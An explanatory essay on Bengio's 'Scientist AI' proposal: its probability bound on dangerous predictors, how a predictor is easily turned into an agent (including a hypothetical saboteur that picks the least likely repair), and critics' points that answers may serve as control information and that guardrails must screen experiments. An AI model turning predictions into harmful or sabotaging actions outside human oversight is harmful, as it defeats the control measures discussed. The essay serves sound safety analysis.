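If R, the share of predictors that are dangerous, is at most one in a billion, and C, the factor by which training makes them more common, is at most a thousand, then the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because training never rewards such underestimates. These arguments are plausible, but they are not part of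 the proof, and no one has yet measured either number for a large model. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the network might contain beliefs it can't express in language, and they exclude misuse and honest mistakes from the guarantee.

A predictor needs little added to it to become an agent. Bengio told Rob Wiblin in an April 2026 interview that one can get a policy just by asking how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. Suppose a predictor estimates that three ways of repairing a server have success probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. A program that carries out the option most likely to succeed is a repair agent. If it carried out the least likely option instead, it would be more like a saboteur, even though the predictor and the question would be the same.

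Critics can fairly say that a predictor people can easily convert into an agent offers little protection once it is in use. Defenders answer that people can at least see the agent's goal. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a separate program might propose installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. An engineer can read and change the program's goal, which she can't easily do with a tendency spread across a network's weights. Bengio also told Wiblin that he was working on an agent with the same kind of guarantees as the predictor, but the published safety argument does not cover agents that people build on top of the predictor.

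The LessWrong post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that even a system that only answers questions could be dangerous. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do the research. The answer would be control information for anyone who followed it, even though the system itself had no goal. The guardrail could withhold the answer if its definition of harm covered the agent's later behaviour and the predictor could predict that behaviour.

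The post's other main objection is that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, because the same correlations can arise from different causes. One reader replied that some causal assumptions are easy to come by, such as that causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they call something a cause. The 2025 proposal also allows for experiments. A component would suggest those likely to reduce uncertainty the most, and humans would carry them out. But a harmful experiment can be more informative than a safe one, so the guardrail would screen the suggestions.
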